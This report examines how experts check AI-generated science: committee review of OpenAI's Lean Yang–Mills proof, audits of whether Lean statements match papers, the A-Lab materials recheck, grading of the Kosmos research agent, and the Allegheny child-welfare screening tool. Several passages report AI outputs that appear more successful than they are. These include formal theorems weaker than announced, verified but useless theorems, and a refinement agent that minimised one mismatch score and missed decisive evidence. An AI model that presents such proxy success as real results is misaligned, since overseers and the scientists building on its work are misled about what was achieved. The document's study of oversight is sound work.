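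The physicist David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize, chaired the committee that checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so he had helped define the theorem that OpenAI had to prove. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, describes the proof as one subproblem in a larger result that also concerns the theory of quarks and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

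At least one committee member, Michael Douglas, probably had experience with Lean. He is presumably the user "mrdouglasny", whose project *lgt* contains Lean proofs about a simplified version of Yang–Mills theory in which a grid replaces continuous space. By May 2026 the project had complete proofs of its two main theorems, which establish a mass gap for the grid version under certain conditions. The committee did not mention any member's experience with Lean in its statements of 3 and 25 November.

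The committee worked under written rules and procedures, which it attached to the earlier of these statements. In the statements themselves, it committed to giving a full day's notice before releasing any material made by the model and to following only policies that it could apply to anyone, not just to OpenAI.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were concentrating on whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version matched the written argument. They were mainly asking the first of Buzzard's questions. By 25 November, they had found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first, in their words, "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The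 committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

Their statement does not describe the weakness, but one could arise in the following way. An existence theorem establishes that an object with certain properties exists. Suppose the properties are those that physicists require of any quantum field theory, such as agreement with special relativity. Theories whose particles never interact also have these properties, and mathematicians have known for decades that such theories exist. Such a theorem could be true, and its proof flawless, without having anything to do with Yang–Mills theory. To rule this out, someone must add properties that distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other quantum field theories.

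A physicist can choose those properties without knowing how the AI model works. The Yang–Mills review is therefore a clear case of domain experts finding a fault that the software could not find. The fault was in the proposed test, and the underlying construction turned out to be sound. The committee is describing its own usefulness, but other experts can now compare the two versions of the test.

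### Credit and the withheld proof

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof-checking kernel could not have detected this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not who had the ideas first. Detecting it requires people who know the literature well enough to recognise a known method when it is presented differently.

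The committee annoyed many mathematicians by holding back the proof while checking it. On 5 November, Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reported that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 pages of written proof would have to wait. The release went ahead on 10 November with a part still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026).

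Douglas and colleagues conceded on 25 November that there were good arguments on both sides. In their defence, they had neither expected nor asked for the proof, and felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. They also thought their findings had vindicated them, because publishing at once would have given readers a theorem that fell short of the announcement and a paper that did not give proper credit. They compared a short, fixed delay to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds papers while moderators look at them.

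The delay also meant that only a few people could look for errors in a result OpenAI had already publicised. By contrast, when Alpöge released the whole Riemann proof, volunteers checked it within a day. The comparison is not entirely fair to the committee, which had to work out the right statement, while the volunteers already had one they trusted. But other mathematicians could have helped work out the statement too, and might have spotted the weakness sooner.

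The committee eventually decided that the group applying a policy on delaying releases should not also set that policy. It called for an open discussion among physicists, preferably organised by a professional society, and promised not to delay any releases before that discussion took place. On 25 November it published all of OpenAI's remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of.

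This gave up most of the committee's formal power. It could no longer withhold the files, and it had never been able to stop OpenAI from announcing the result, which OpenAI did before the review. The committee can still publish its assessments, which matter because the physicists who will decide whether to build on the result take them seriously. It has also offered to look at other people's work on Yang–Mills theory, but warned that it cannot promise to review every submission.

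### Hundreds of theorems at once

The committee took about a month to check one theorem, and OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers. According to Buzzard's Xena post, about 290 of them came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the Lean versions were complete.

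One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive result but which is not the conjecture. A journalist who learned that the paper comes with Lean code would probably assume that the code proves the conjecture. OpenAI has had to withdraw three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

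Even when the code states the main theorem, experts may struggle to read the statement. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, is more than 10,000 lines long because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary concepts.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder still. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of it in October. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

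This is better evidence than it may seem, because if one definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so it couldn't be proved. But this rules out only some mistakes. If a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and less informative, and Lean would still accept the proof.

Mickus and Petkevičius audited a joint project on the platform Prove2Me to find faster ways to multiply very large numbers. The platform marked 5 of the project's 10 main goals as "Proved". The auditors compared each formal statement with the claim it was supposed to express, and found that only three established the full claim. The other two covered only particular numerical values or finite tables. The platform marked 88% of the project's 289 entries as proved, but that figure is a poor measure of how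 many main goals the project had reached.

They also studied a session in which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open problem. It produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them brought it closer to a solution. A manager who judged progress by the number of verified theorems would have wrongly concluded that the session was going well.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published in August. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. Mistakes could enter during the write-up or the translation, so an auditor has to check that the paper and the Lean code are about the same theorem. The audit also describes an earlier OpenAI exercise in which a proof seemed likely to be correct until outside experts criticised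 it.

### Help with reading the statement

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote a Lean proof of a theorem that underlies a well-known result in quantum computing. One of the people who had written the original paper then joined the team in tracing the main statement through every definition to Lean's most basic terms, looking for extra assumptions or weakened conclusions. This kind of check is close to ideal, since few people know better what a theorem should mean than those who first proved it. But it takes a lot of their time, and they would need to read Lean or work with someone who does.

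Several new tools try to reduce both demands. *EconCSLib* (2026), a system for research in economics and computation, shows each statement from a paper next to its Lean version. It also shows a translation of the Lean code back into ordinary mathematical notation, made by an AI that hasn't seen the paper. An expert compares the versions and records a verdict. The developers call this step the key bottleneck and say that most of the problems they have found arise there, such as a Lean statement that assumes something the paper proves.

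*PaperFormalizer* (2026) breaks the comparison into smaller pieces. It links each condition in a Lean theorem to the assumption in the paper that it is meant to express, and marks conditions that do not appear in the paper's text. The paper's author can then confirm each one without reading the Lean proof. On a paper about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. Authors may find this useful even if they don't plan to publish Lean code.

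Other tools use a second AI model to make the comparison. The tool in *Beyond the Library* (2026) translates Lean code back into plain language and compares the result with the intended theorem. It first deletes any comments in the code, because an AI wrote those too, and a comment about what the code is supposed to prove could mislead the second model. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI audit with a similar purpose, in which the model receives a paper and its Lean statement and looks for subtle errors.

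Experts can't fully rely on AI models to judge whether Lean code contains a paper's results. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a tool for tracing which theorems in a paper have a Lean proof. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests with LeanTrail in which 17.9% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be in the code were there only in a weakened form. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that the code did contain.

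At these error rates, if Gemini approved 100 statements, about 18 could be weaker than the paper's, and an expert would have to recheck all 100 to find them. GPT-6 Sol could approve roughly half of the good statements and leave the rest to people. That would save a lot of work if its clean record holds for harder mathematics. Mickus and Petkevičius still consider it essential for a person to compare the statement with the original paper.

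People who do not know Lean can also have AI write it for them. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never used Lean, had submitted a paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the claim and suggested formalising it. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents and found that one step of the proof did not work. The manuscript had shown that a certain formula was not the square of another formula, but the argument needed its value never to be a square number. The first does not guarantee the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Fukui noticed the error, which Lean did not point out, because Lean required the missing claim to be written down separately and the paper contained no proof of it.

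### Correct, but understood by nobody

All these tools help people check what a theorem states, but using them still takes time. If an expert needed one day for each of OpenAI's 290 Lean statements, checking them all would take more than a working year. A few hundred specialists could share the work, but the right specialist may be busy, and AI models can produce the next batch much faster than experts can check it.

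In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a research area in optimisation or physical science and told them to make progress. Within weeks the researchers had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review, and they estimated that a full review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Most of these scientists still save time overall, but the survey relies on their own estimates and cannot measure how many errors they missed.

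One response to the shortage of time is to trust Lean and put off reading the proof. Yuen does this openly in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Yuen had proved a partial result on the problem in 2016 and hoped to return to it. When OpenAI's model solved it, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly" a Lean version, and expected to need some time to digest the argument. This is a sensible first reaction, but it becomes risky if every specialist presumes that another has read the statement.

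The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the whole approach. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that nobody understood the proof or could reasonably take responsibility for it, and that AI companies were putting technical validity ahead of clarity and accountability. It also argued that no mathematician could be fully certain that the proof was correct. This last complaint is weak, because nobody can be fully certain about a long human proof either, and few of those have passed as many independent checks as this one.

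The complaint about understanding is much stronger. Alpöge admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version, drafted with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. In Humphreys's terms, the proof was epistemically opaque to everyone. In Ratti's terms, mathematicians had excellent "tracking", because the proof met a standard they accept, but almost no "tracing", because nobody could follow how it reached its result.

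This may improve fairly quickly. Fukui reports that by 25 November a rewritten version had cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 113,000. Other mathematicians have begun to write guides, and three of them have proposed a joint project to produce a proof that people can read. Until they succeed, some of the Yang–Mills committee's checks will be very hard to repeat for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's note names several methods that the argument draws on, but to check whether it gives proper credit, someone has to recognise other people's ideas in the proof itself, and the original contains no comments.

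## Crystallographers rechecking an automated chemistry laboratory

Chemists have no equivalent of the proof-checking kernel that can settle whether an AI model's proof is valid. To check a claim to have made a new material, they have to infer what a powder contains from measurements. In 2023 A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California, also left that inference to software. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Soon afterwards, according to Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, began using social media to point out serious problems with the work. He had no part in the project and worked from what the team had published.

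### How A-Lab chose its recipes

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. The team picked compounds calculated to be stable or nearly stable, meaning they would release little or no energy by breaking up into other compounds. The team also checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones. In their supplementary information, Szymanski and colleagues describe how it did this for a magnesium nickel phosphate. The model began with the most common source of each ingredient. It then searched 28,598 materials from the literature for a similar one, found a barium magnesium phosphate, and replaced the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model suggested the temperature.

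Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm identified which intermediate compounds had formed and proposed a recipe that avoided the unhelpful ones. Only 37% of the 355 recipes produced their target, but A-Lab could try several recipes for each target.

### How X-rays identify a powder

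The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays. At most angles the reflections from successive layers cancel out. They reinforce each other at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between matching layers and θ is the angle at which the beam meets them. A detector records a peak at each such angle, and chemists plot the peaks against 2θ. The peaks' positions give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which elements sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

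To identify a powder, chemists guess which compounds it contains and calculate the pattern they would produce. They then adjust details such as the spacing and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, a step called Rietveld refinement. A close match does not prove the guess right, since a different set of compounds may match equally well. At A-Lab, machine-learning models made the guess and an AI agent did the refinement.

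The critics' main complaint concerned compositional disorder. A chessboard with a nickel atom on every black square and a magnesium atom on every white one would be ordered. If the same atoms were placed on the squares at random, it would be compositionally disordered. Disorder is very common in real crystals, but the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom on a site. Its "new" compounds may therefore be ordered versions of disordered ones that chemists have known for decades.

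### One compound: Mg₃NiO₄

Palgrave worked with Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, and others to recheck all of A-Lab's products. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One of the clearest results involves an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom.

The predicted structure alternates between layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel and layers with no nickel. Layers of the same kind are 4.203 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual copper X-ray source, whose wavelength is 1.541 ångströms, Bragg's law gives sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so a peak should appear at 2θ = 21.1°.

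At 21.1°, reflections from the in-between layers are exactly out of step with the rest. If the two kinds of layer differ, the reflections cancel only partly and leave a peak. If nickel and magnesium are mixed at random, all layers are alike on average, so the reflections cancel completely. A-Lab's published pattern has no peak at this angle.

The spacing suggests what the powder was instead. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same basic structure, with spacings of 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms, and they mix in any proportion. The spacing of a mixture lies between the two, roughly in line with its composition:

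nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

This is very close to the one quarter that the recipe would give. The laboratory had almost certainly made a random mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years as a catalyst. The laboratory had also needed human help, because the compound formed only after staff reground the powder and heated it again.

The A-Lab paper claimed the ordered structure, but the structure file published with it was the disordered version. Szymanski and colleagues had suspected that disorder explained some of the poor matches, and had substituted disordered structures in those cases. This improved the match, but most of the disordered compounds were already on record and therefore not new.

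### What the recheck found

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products, the original 41 and two made with human help. A-Lab had classified 36 as full successes and seven as partial ones. The critics found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matched the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
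| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The third problem affected two thirds of the claimed successes. Five of the products were lead antimony oxides related to Naples Yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

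Poor matches could hide a failed reaction. A-Lab's refinement for a barium zirconium tin oxide left several peaks unexplained. The critics accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted starting ingredients.

The crystallographers accepted that A-Lab had made three of its targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%, but other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

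For some products, this conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so X-rays barely distinguish an ordered arrangement of the two from a disordered one. For a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the deciding peak would be at 9.3°, but A-Lab's measurements began at 10°. The critics could not rule out a new material in such cases, but they argued, reasonably, that anyone who claims one must show that known materials cannot explain the data.

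### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that, in Ceder's view, confirmed the results. Ceder had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The formal correction came more than two years later. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, with four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 that the critics counted. The team dropped another compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The correction also explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and that readers could misinterpret the original wording.

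This explanation is only partly convincing. The 2023 article did describe its targets as new to the laboratory, but it added that, to the team's knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58. The corrected version removes this claim about science as a whole and replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the title.

The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this standard because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. The article still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as one of the two compounds made after regrinding. The team did adopt a test close to the one the critics had asked for, and says that in each of the 36 successes, no satisfactory match is possible without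 the target. The two sides can therefore agree about many of the powders but disagree about what A-Lab achieved.

Corrections also spread slowly. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a later review, credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

### What the critics needed

The critics did not have A-Lab's raw data, so they used software to trace the published graphs and recover the measurements. This gave them lower-quality data, and they did not claim that their own refinements were definitive. They also used a database of about 200,000 known crystal structures, along with older papers that the database did not cover. Above all, they knew which elements tend to share a site in a crystal, and so which alternatives to test. They did not need access to A-Lab's AI models, and they could not have learned from how those models worked that a compound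 was already in the literature.

The technical details do help explain why the software failed. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the refinement agent on eight patterns of a single compound and rewarded it for reducing one number that measures the overall mismatch. A small missing peak hardly changes that number, but it can show that a compound is not ordered as claimed. The agent may have done what its designers specified (passing verification, in model assurance terms) and still have been the wrong tool for deciding whether a material was new (failing validation).

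Checking the products one at a time also exposed a fault in the whole system. One disordered product might have been bad luck, but two dozen suggested a problem with the database that supplied the targets. The paper had passed peer review, but nobody with the critics' knowledge had both checked the patterns this way and had the authority to delay publication. The critics could only publish their objections and wait. A crystallographer with that authority could have checked the 43 patterns for a small fraction of what the laboratory cost to build.

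### A new test of predicted materials

Choosing better targets would prevent some of these errors. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. The physicists melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and compared each X-ray pattern with both ordered and disordered models. Only three previously unreported compounds formed a predicted ordered structure. Ten targets formed disordered versions, and many of the others separated into mixtures.

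A model that estimates the chance of disorder from a chemical formula alone would have given a useful warning. It put the chance of disorder above 50% for nine of the ten disordered products, and at 20% or less for the three new compounds. But several targets with almost no predicted disorder also failed, so the model cannot replace the experiment.

These specialists knew about the A-Lab dispute but still missed earlier work at first. They had relied mainly on database labels to exclude known compounds, and they found papers reporting three of their products only when they later searched more thoroughly. One of the three was in the main database of known structures, although the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical".

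Knowledge of a chemical family may help more than a larger database. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Gautier and others searched one well-understood family and made 15 of the 16 new compounds they attempted. Another group ran a similar search among sulfides and selenides and made none of the 15 compounds it attempted, so the method alone does not explain the first group's success.

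### Grading an AI research agent

A-Lab's critics had 43 products to examine. AI research agents, which analyse data and write reports with little supervision, produce much more to check. Kosmos, one such agent from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in its reports cites either a paper or the analysis behind it.

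Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. They judged 85.5% accurate among those based on data analysis, 82.1% among those based on the literature, and only 57.9% among those that combined the two into an interpretation.

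The interpretations, usually what a reader wants from a report, were the least reliable part. Judging from the percentages, there were only 19 of them and the experts supported 11, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. If five statements each have a 79.4% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 32% of the time.

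The graders did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves, which kept Kosmos's reasoning from swaying them. However, a grader who chose a different but equally defensible method might mark a sound statement as refuted. A statement could also count as supported even if the paper Kosmos cited for it did not support it.

Some of the errors that Mitchener and colleagues describe needed the same kind of knowledge as the A-Lab recheck:

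- Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant linked to heart scarring disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds. Databases of predicted binding sites show none at that position.
- In data on brain cells, it fitted curves whose centres lay far below any observed value. The researchers discarded them as nonsensical.
- It concluded that cooled mouse brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The data recorded amounts at one moment, not rates of production, so they could not settle the question.

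In three of the seven projects, people had already reached the main finding, so the collaborating scientists could compare Kosmos's answer with it. Most overseers would lack this advantage.

The company estimates that an expert would need about four months to read the papers and do the analyses in one run, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. A reviewer who retraced every step would need about as long. Every statement has a citation, which makes spot checks easier, but someone still has to choose which statements to check.

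### Sorting papers that nobody has read

That choice becomes harder when an AI system writes whole papers. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) began running in February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a tool that helps scientists decide which of these papers to read.

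The tool places papers on a map, with similar ones close together, and colours them by review score. Other displays show which criticisms tend to occur together and how topics change over time. A scientist might start with the scores, look for recurring faults, and then pick out unusual papers to read closely. Among the first 103 papers, those with low scores more often had weak comparisons with baselines, missing related work and insufficient statistical testing. A scientist could use that list of faults without knowing how FARS works.

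But an automated reviewer, PaperReview.ai, gave the scores, rather than experts. It scored about three quarters of the papers in the "acceptable" range. This is much weaker evidence than the Kosmos grading, in which people tried to reproduce individual claims. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review, and that their tool does not validate claims or replace experts.

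In the A-Lab case, an automated reviewer that did not check for compositional disorder might still have flagged the poor matches, but it would have missed the most common fault, and a map of its criticisms would have omitted that fault too. Pal and Mueller suggest giving borderline papers extra attention. Experts should also read some papers chosen at random, including ones with high scores, because otherwise they cannot learn what the automated reviewer misses.

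## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Unlike hurricane forecasters, people who screen calls about suspected child abuse and neglect may never learn whether they decided correctly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports justify sending an investigator to a family's home. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that before 2016 screeners heard about their mistakes only in the very rare cases when a child had died or nearly died. Since August 2016 they have had a score from a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

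### From a call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. For all other reports, most of which allege neglect, county staff decide whether to investigate. The score plays a part only in these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of Rittenhouse and colleagues' sample.

The current tool estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates the report. It uses county records on everyone named in the report, including parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators. The records cover earlier child-welfare reports, contact with courts, jail and other county services, and the child's birth. Race is not an input. The model scores each child in the home from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score.

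The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and it used records of public benefits, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). The developers dropped both this prediction and the benefits records in 2018.

A caseworker gathers information, assesses the family and makes a recommendation before running the tool. This fits the advice to withhold a model's output until the person has reached a view. But the supervisor, who makes the final decision, receives the report with the score attached.

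If the score is above 17 and a child in the report is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves screening the report out, which means closing it without an investigation. Low scores can trigger a notice that recommends screening out, but staff can investigate anyway without special approval, so it is easier to override the tool when the score is low.

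### The ethical review

The county commissioned a review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *Ethical Analysis* (2017) was based on two papers that the developers had written in early 2016. Dare and Gambrill asked whether families could consent to this use of their records, how errors and stigma would affect them, whether the tool would reinforce racial bias, and whether the county could offer effective help to the families it identified.

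Dare and Gambrill argued mainly that the tool should be judged by whether it would do better than the screeners, who were already making these decisions with errors and biases of their own. They took it as established that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists or even very good professionals, and they found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument.

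They also thought it mattered when the tool runs. The developers had chosen to score families after a call, rather than every child at birth. Meaningful consent is nearly impossible in either case, since people often have no choice about giving their details to courts or public services. But a call gives the county some reason to look at a family's records, and a diligent screener could already look up the same information.

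Race was a harder problem because Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with child welfare, and a model trained on biased records could repeat the bias. Dare and Gambrill compared this with policing. If officers stop young Black men more often because of prejudice, the records make these men look riskier, and a model will recommend stopping them again. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads first to a home visit, which can establish the family's actual risk, and then to help rather than punishment.

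Dare and Gambrill had some evidence that visits were valuable. County rules required staff to visit before deciding on any report about a child under seven. In these cases screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children than white ones, but for older children, when no visit was required, they were more inclined to investigate Black children. Dare and Gambrill also suggested that some of the racial difference might reflect greater need caused by poverty, though they conceded in a footnote that poverty did not seem to explain all of it.

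Their approval came with conditions:

- The county should have rules for using information about people who are not the main concern of the call.
- Only trained staff who need the scores should see them.
- Training should stress that the scores can be wrong, and should guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes.
- Any help should be effective, supportive and as unintrusive as possible.
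- The county should keep monitoring the tool, and should not treat it as an opportunity to cut child-protection budgets.

In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) agreed with the conclusions and repeated the argument about accuracy.

Critics have challenged that argument most directly. Cheng and colleagues question what the tool accurately predicts, since removal from home is not the same as abuse. They also describe an investigation as possibly traumatic and a step towards separating a family. According to the tool's own documentation, investigations can harm families. If so, the contrast with policing is weaker than Dare and Gambrill supposed, because a family with a wrongly high score suffers some of the harm before anyone can help it. Other critics, whom Cheng and colleagues cite, object that debates about a tool's fairness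 do not address the structural problems of child welfare.

Dare and Gambrill also did not discuss whether families should be able to see or challenge their scores. They did not consider whether the county might later use the model for other purposes, although much of their case depended on the model running only after a call. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, devoted a section to this problem, known as function creep, when reviewing a separate county project for babies and families.

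A more practical limitation was that the two ethicists reviewed the tool's design rather than the working system. Their April 2017 report describes the tool as a proposal, although screeners had been using it for eight months. By then, a software fault was giving some families the wrong score. The ethicists could not have found the fault by reading the developers' papers, and unlike a standing ethics committee, they had no continuing role that would let them learn of it later.

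### When the tool showed the wrong score

The fault affected the live connection to the county's databases. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool might treat a parent with a criminal record as having none. Most of the resulting scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing screeners false scores about real children would have been unethical.

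The researchers recalculated the score each report should have received and compared it with the one staff had seen. Their data covered January 2015 to December 2017 and included 11,802 reports that staff could choose whether to investigate. If staff had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

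Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screening staff sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, but only around 30% of the others. The investigators, who do not see the score, tended to agree with these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose true score was higher went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

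Staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They were somewhat less likely to investigate reports that the tool flagged as mandatory by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates. One reason may be the rule requiring a supervisor's approval. Another may be that staff most fear screening out a child who later comes to harm.

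Staff followed the tool selectively, as an overseer should. After the county introduced it, the investigation rate for reports that met the true threshold for a mandatory investigation rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

However, staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They could read the correct records in the county's database, and they knew what the caller had said. A screener who saw a long history of neglect would have had good reason to investigate regardless of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Staff hired later might depend on the tool more.

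Case review therefore limited the damage but did not expose the fault, which affected scores for well over a year. The tool displayed only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff who saw the inputs might have spotted the false zeros, but might also have trusted the inputs and stopped checking the original records. Routinely comparing the tool's inputs with the database would have been a more reliable way to find the fault, but it requires technical staff.

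### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county has never relied on the score alone. The researchers initially found that, under this rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in staff decisions was 9 points.

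Days before the paper was presented in 2022, the county sent a corrected dataset. The old one had errors in children's ID numbers, and new rules for excluding cases cut the records from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Gap in the original analysis |
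|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |

*Discretionary reports only. Gaps are in percentage points.*

The main finding still held, since staff had a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have had. The size of the difference depends partly on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool labels scores of 15 and above as high risk. When they tried cut-offs from 10 to 20, staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every one, but 15 produced the second-largest gap.

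The corrected figures also weaken a claim in the tool's favour. The original analysis found that the gap in staff decisions narrowed by more than two points after the tool was introduced, but the new one found that it narrowed by only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance or some other change.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group are in more danger, investigating them at the same rate as others would leave some of them unprotected. Researchers would need to know which children were in danger to judge whether the difference that staff removed was justified.

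### What the caller said

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how staff came to disagree with the tool. The most important information available to staff but not to the tool was the content of the call. One caseworker said that even a report of a father killing the mother in front of the children would not affect the score.

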